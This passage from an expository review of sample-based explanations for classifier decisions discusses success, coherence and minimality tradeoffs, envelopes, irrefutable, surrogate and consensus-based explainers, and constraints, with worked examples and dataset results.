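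Later work uses similar definitions. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), call sample-based abductive explanations "optimistic", because a larger sample may show that a reason needs more literals but never that it needs fewer. In their example, "x₁ = 1" is a reason for class 1 in a sample of seven of the 16 possible instances. In the full set, three of the eight instances with x₁ = 1 are in class 0, so the reason becomes "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1". *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents explanations of this kind as "a rigorous alternative" to those from tools such as Anchors. They are rigorous in that they have no exceptions in the sample, whereas an anchor may have some.

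### What the tests leave out

In the main text, Amgoud and colleagues don't name the classifier whose decisions the functions explained, and they refer to supplementary material for the implementation. They also don't report there how much the percentages vary between shuffles. These details matter because the number of conflicts depends on how the classes are spread over the feature space and on which instances are in the sample.

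The paper reports no running times, although the numbers of arguments and extensions can both grow exponentially. Marques-Silva and colleagues have since reduced the number of steps needed to find one plausible explanation from the order of m × n² to m × n, for m instances and n features. Their algorithms don't resolve conflicts between explanations, so this result doesn't show how the argumentation method would scale.

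Amgoud and colleagues recommend Mix for banking and healthcare but report no results for it. It would probably have matched Cardi on these datasets. Mix only narrows down Cardi's extensions by class, so with two classes it can differ from Cardi only if a one-class extension ties for the most rows covered. A useful test of Mix, or of Cardc, would need a dataset with more than two classes.

Amgoud and colleagues also write that their results confirm explanations generated from datasets, "as done by Anchors", are generally incorrect. They did not run Anchors or LIME. Anchors samples variants of the instance it explains, and its rules may have some exceptions. Conflicts among exception-free reasons from a random sample are therefore weak evidence of how often those rules fail.

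None of the tests used text, where a feature might be the presence of a word and the feature space would be far too large to build. The experiments also didn't include human judgments of the explanations, so they provide no evidence on whether a bank customer or a classifier's designer would find the explanations useful.

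## When every decision must be explained: what to give up

Cooper and Amgoud note that people may have a legal right to a reason for decisions that affect them, such as a refused loan, job or visa, or a medical diagnosis. The coherent functions of 2023 are poorly suited to providing one for every decision, since in the tests they usually left many instances without a reason.

Because of the impossibility theorem, a method that works from a sample can't always provide success, coherence and minimality together. A bank that drops success leaves some applicants without a reason. If it drops coherence, everyone gets a short reason, but a future applicant may match both a reason for acceptance and a reason for refusal. If it drops minimality, everyone gets a reason and no applicant matches reasons for both outcomes, but some reasons are longer than the sample requires.

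Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui argue for dropping minimality. The right to an explanation favours keeping success, and the need to avoid erroneous explanations favours keeping coherence. The argument for coherence is weaker, because coherent reasons can still be false.

Their results offer another reason to give up minimality *on the sample*, which conflicts with success and coherence. Exact abductive explanations satisfy both properties and are minimal across the whole feature space. A literal that looks superfluous on the sample may therefore be necessary for the real classifier's decision. In the two-row loan sample, for example, minimality forces a method to leave "default = no" out of the reason for the acceptance, although the classifier requires it.

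Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove similar impossibility theorems for explanations of what would have changed a decision.

### One extra literal

In the earlier four-row sample, "a = 0" for row 000 (class plus) clashed with "b = 1" for row 111 (class minus). Each was the only plausible explanation of its row. Lengthening the first to "a = 0 and b = 0" removes the clash, because the two reasons then require different values of b. The other two rows keep their reasons, "b = 0 and c = 1" for 101 and "a = 1 and c = 0" for 100. Every row then has a reason, and any two reasons for different classes require different values of some feature.

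The literal "b = 0" is superfluous on the sample, and it is the whole cost of having both success and coherence here.

Lengthening the reason for 111 to "a = 1 and b = 1" would work equally well. The first repair puts the unseen instances 010 and 011 in class minus, while the second puts them in class plus. Choosing between the repairs is as arbitrary as choosing between tied extensions in the 2023 method, but here both options explain every row.

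### Envelopes

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui turn this kind of repair into a general construction. Without minimality, a reason for a row only has to be a *sufficient reason*, meaning any part of the row that matches no sampled row of another class. An *envelope* is a set of sufficient reasons that meets two conditions:

- Any two of its members for different classes are inconsistent with each other.
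- Every row in the sample contains at least one member.

Every sample has an envelope, because the full rows form one. Two different rows always disagree on some feature, so no instance can match both.

An explainer based on an envelope explains each row with all the envelope's members that the row contains. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui prove that these are the only explainers that satisfy success and coherence and whose explanations are parts of the instance. One step of their proof is that such explanations can't have exceptions in the sample. Suppose an explanation for row x also matched row y, which has a different class. By success, y has an explanation of its own, which is part of y. Both explanations then match y, so they are consistent with each other, which coherence forbids for explanations of different classes.

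### Three ways to choose an envelope

The *trivial explainer* uses the sample as the envelope. The reason for a refused loan is then the entire application, so the applicant learns nothing from it. Even this fallback requires every instance to have the same fixed set of features. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that sufficient reasons exist in that setting but not in general. For example, a longer text can contain all of a shorter one and still belong to another class.

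The *irrefutable explainer* keeps every sufficient reason that conflicts with no sufficient reason for another class. Amgoud's 2021 function applied the same rule only to minimal reasons, so if it deleted all of them, no explanation was left. The irrefutable explainer always keeps at least the full row. A reason for another class could conflict with that row only if it were consistent with it and therefore part of it, but no part of a sampled row can be a sufficient reason for another class.

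Finding a short irrefutable reason takes polynomial time, because one can test a candidate without listing all the reasons that might conflict with it. To test a candidate, one takes each sampled row of another class and removes the literals that contradict the candidate. The row provides a conflict if and only if the remaining literals are still a sufficient reason for it, because if they aren't, no subset of them is. To find a short reason, one starts with the full row to be explained and goes through its literals in turn, dropping each one if the rest still pass the test.

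The *surrogate explainer* fits a simpler classifier to the sample and explains that classifier instead of the original. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui use a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time until it reaches a class. A tree can always classify every sampled row correctly, though it may have to overfit. The explanations are the reasons that hold for the tree across the whole feature space. They are coherent because the tree gives each instance only one class, and computing them takes polynomial time.

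The table gives the shortest reasons that each approach produces on the four-row sample.

| Row | Class | Minimal on the sample | Irrefutable | Tree that tests b first | Tree that tests a first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | plus | a = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0 |
| 101 | plus | b = 0, c = 1 | b = 0, c = 1 | b = 0, c = 1 | b = 0, c = 1 |
| 111 | minus | b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1 |
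| 100 | minus | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0 | a = 1, c = 0 |

The irrefutable explainer lengthens both of the clashing reasons, and its explanations imply nothing about 010 and 011. Each tree lengthens only one of them, so its explanations imply a class for both instances. ID3, a classic algorithm for building decision trees, scores a and b equally as the first test here, so the explanations depend on how it breaks the tie.

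### Fourteen literals or one

The irrefutable explainer's caution makes its reasons longer when there are more features. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui compare the two approaches on the zoo dataset, which has 16 features and seven classes. One irrefutable reason they report for classifying the antelope as a mammal has 14 literals, including giving milk and having hair, but also having a tail, not being venomous and not being able to fly. Dropping any one of the 14 would create a conflict.

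The sample covers very little of the feature space, which is why the reason is so long. Fifteen of the features are yes/no and the other has six values, which makes 196,608 possible instances. The 101 animals have only 59 distinct profiles.

For the same data, ID3 builds a tree that first tests whether the animal gives milk. This test separates all the mammals from the other animals, so the tree's reason for the antelope is just "gives milk". The reason for the crow is "gives no milk and has feathers". The literal "gives no milk" removes the clash with the antelope's reason.

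The tree's reasons are short because it assigns a class to every unseen instance, and the real classifier may assign a different one. In the seven-row example of Marques-Silva and colleagues, a standard tree fitted to the sample tests only x₁. Its explanation for the class of 1111 is therefore "x₁ = 1", which has exceptions in the full feature space. On the sample, "x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1" is also a plausible explanation of 1111, and it has no exceptions in the full space. The tree can't give this explanation because it doesn't test x₂ or x₄.

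Irrefutable reasons can be false too. In the four-row sample, "a = 0 and b = 0" is irrefutable, but it is false if the unseen instance 001 is in class minus. If its sample grew, a bank using either explainer might have to withdraw a reason it had already given.

### Reasons that new data cannot overturn

In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (2026), Mencía, Béjar and colleagues describe the lack of coherence as an important limitation of sample-based explanations and a source of distrust. They criticise the 2024 remedies for their computation time, the length of their explanations and their assumptions about unseen instances.

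Their own remedy starts from full rows and merges them, an operation logicians call *consensus*. In the loan example, suppose the sample contains two jobless applicants with no past defaults, a renter and a home owner, and the classifier rejected both. Every applicant either rents or owns, so "employed = no and default = no" guarantees rejection. Two more rejected applicants, a renter and a home owner who are both jobless and have past defaults, give "employed = no and default = yes" in the same way. Merging these two results gives "employed = no".

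A set of literals is a consensus-based reason only if every instance in the feature space that matches it is in the sample and has the right class. Such a reason is true of the real classifier, whatever the classifier does elsewhere. Mencía and colleagues prove that, among sample-based reasons, only consensus-based ones have this guarantee and only they are certain to remain valid as the sample grows. Coherence follows because true reasons never contradict each other. The method also satisfies success, since a full row is a consensus-based reason.

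Checking a candidate explanation only requires counting rows. If the explanation leaves out three yes/no features, the sample must contain all eight matching rows, each with the right class. With m rows and n features, listing all the consensus-based reasons for one row takes on the order of m² × n steps, because there are at most m such reasons. Finding a shortest plausible explanation is NP-hard.

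The drawback is length, as the results on three datasets show.

| Dataset | Features | Distinct rows | Mean length of the shortest reason | Shortest reason for any row | Mean seconds per row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoo | 16 | 59 | 14.98 | 14 | 0.0005 |
| Chess | 36 | 3,196 | 33.68 | 31 | 2.13 |
| Car | 6 | 1,728 | 2.10 | 1 | 0.22 |

Reasons in the car data are short because its rows cover the entire feature space. For 16 of the 59 zoo profiles, the only consensus-based reason is the full row. The same is true of every row in the four-row sample, where no two rows of the same class differ in just one feature.

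The sample limits how short these reasons can be, so a faster algorithm would not shorten them. Leaving out k yes/no features requires 2ᵏ matching rows, so 3,196 chess positions can't support a reason that leaves out more than 11 of the 36 features. When Mencía and colleagues enlarged a sample of the car data step by step, most of the shortening came near the end.

A bank that can run its own classifier can get some guaranteed information with less computation by changing one feature of an application at a time and checking whether the class changes. If no other value of the feature changes the class, the remaining literals form a true reason. If some value does change it, every true reason for that decision must include the feature. Mencía and colleagues suggest using such results to check shorter explanations from other methods. A reason that omits a necessary feature is false, though one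 that includes them all may also be false.

### Short reasons at low cost

Other recent work keeps minimality and makes short reasons easier to find. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) introduces a search method that prioritizes the features that rule out the most rows of other classes. In tests on 35 datasets, its reasons averaged 2.48 literals, compared with 2.36 for the shortest possible ones. The slowest case took about one second, while an exact search for the shortest reason took up to 216 seconds.

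This makes it possible to give everyone a short reason with little computation, if clashes are acceptable. The method does nothing to prevent clashes, because it explains each instance separately and checks its reasons only against the sample.

### What known constraints can settle

Some clashes concern only instances that can't exist. Suppose that in the four-row sample "a = 1" means "is a woman" and "b = 1" means "is pregnant". Then "a = 0" and "b = 1" clash only for pregnant men. With a constraint such as Cooper and Amgoud's rule that only women can be pregnant, all four rows could keep their minimal reasons, and no possible person would match reasons for different classes. For the zoo data, a rule that no feathered animal gives milk would likewise allow both "gives milk" and "has feathers" as reasons.

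Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui suggest that using constraints might resolve conflicts and recover more of the true reasons, but they leave this to future work.

Constraints can also create reasons that are correct but irrelevant. Suppose a classifier approves a drug for exactly those patients who are not pregnant. Because men cannot be pregnant, "is a man" guarantees approval for a male patient, although the decision depends only on pregnancy. Cooper and Amgoud remove such reasons by comparing the cases each reason covers. "Not pregnant" covers every man and some women, so it replaces "is a man". On a sample, finding a reason that survives this comparison takes on the order of m² × n² steps.

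Still, all five kinds of sample-based explanation that Cooper and Amgoud examine violate coherence, even if we count only clashes over possible instances, because constraints don't determine the class of a possible instance outside the sample.

If the classifier is available, running it on the disputed instance will refute at least one of the clashing reasons. In the four-row sample without constraints, if the classifier puts 010 in class minus, that refutes "a = 0". The only minimal replacement is "a = 0 and b = 0", and no clash remains. If the classifier puts 010 in class plus, that refutes "b = 1" instead. One of its replacements, "b = 1 and c = 1", then clashes with "a = 0" on the instance 011, so the classifier has to be run again.
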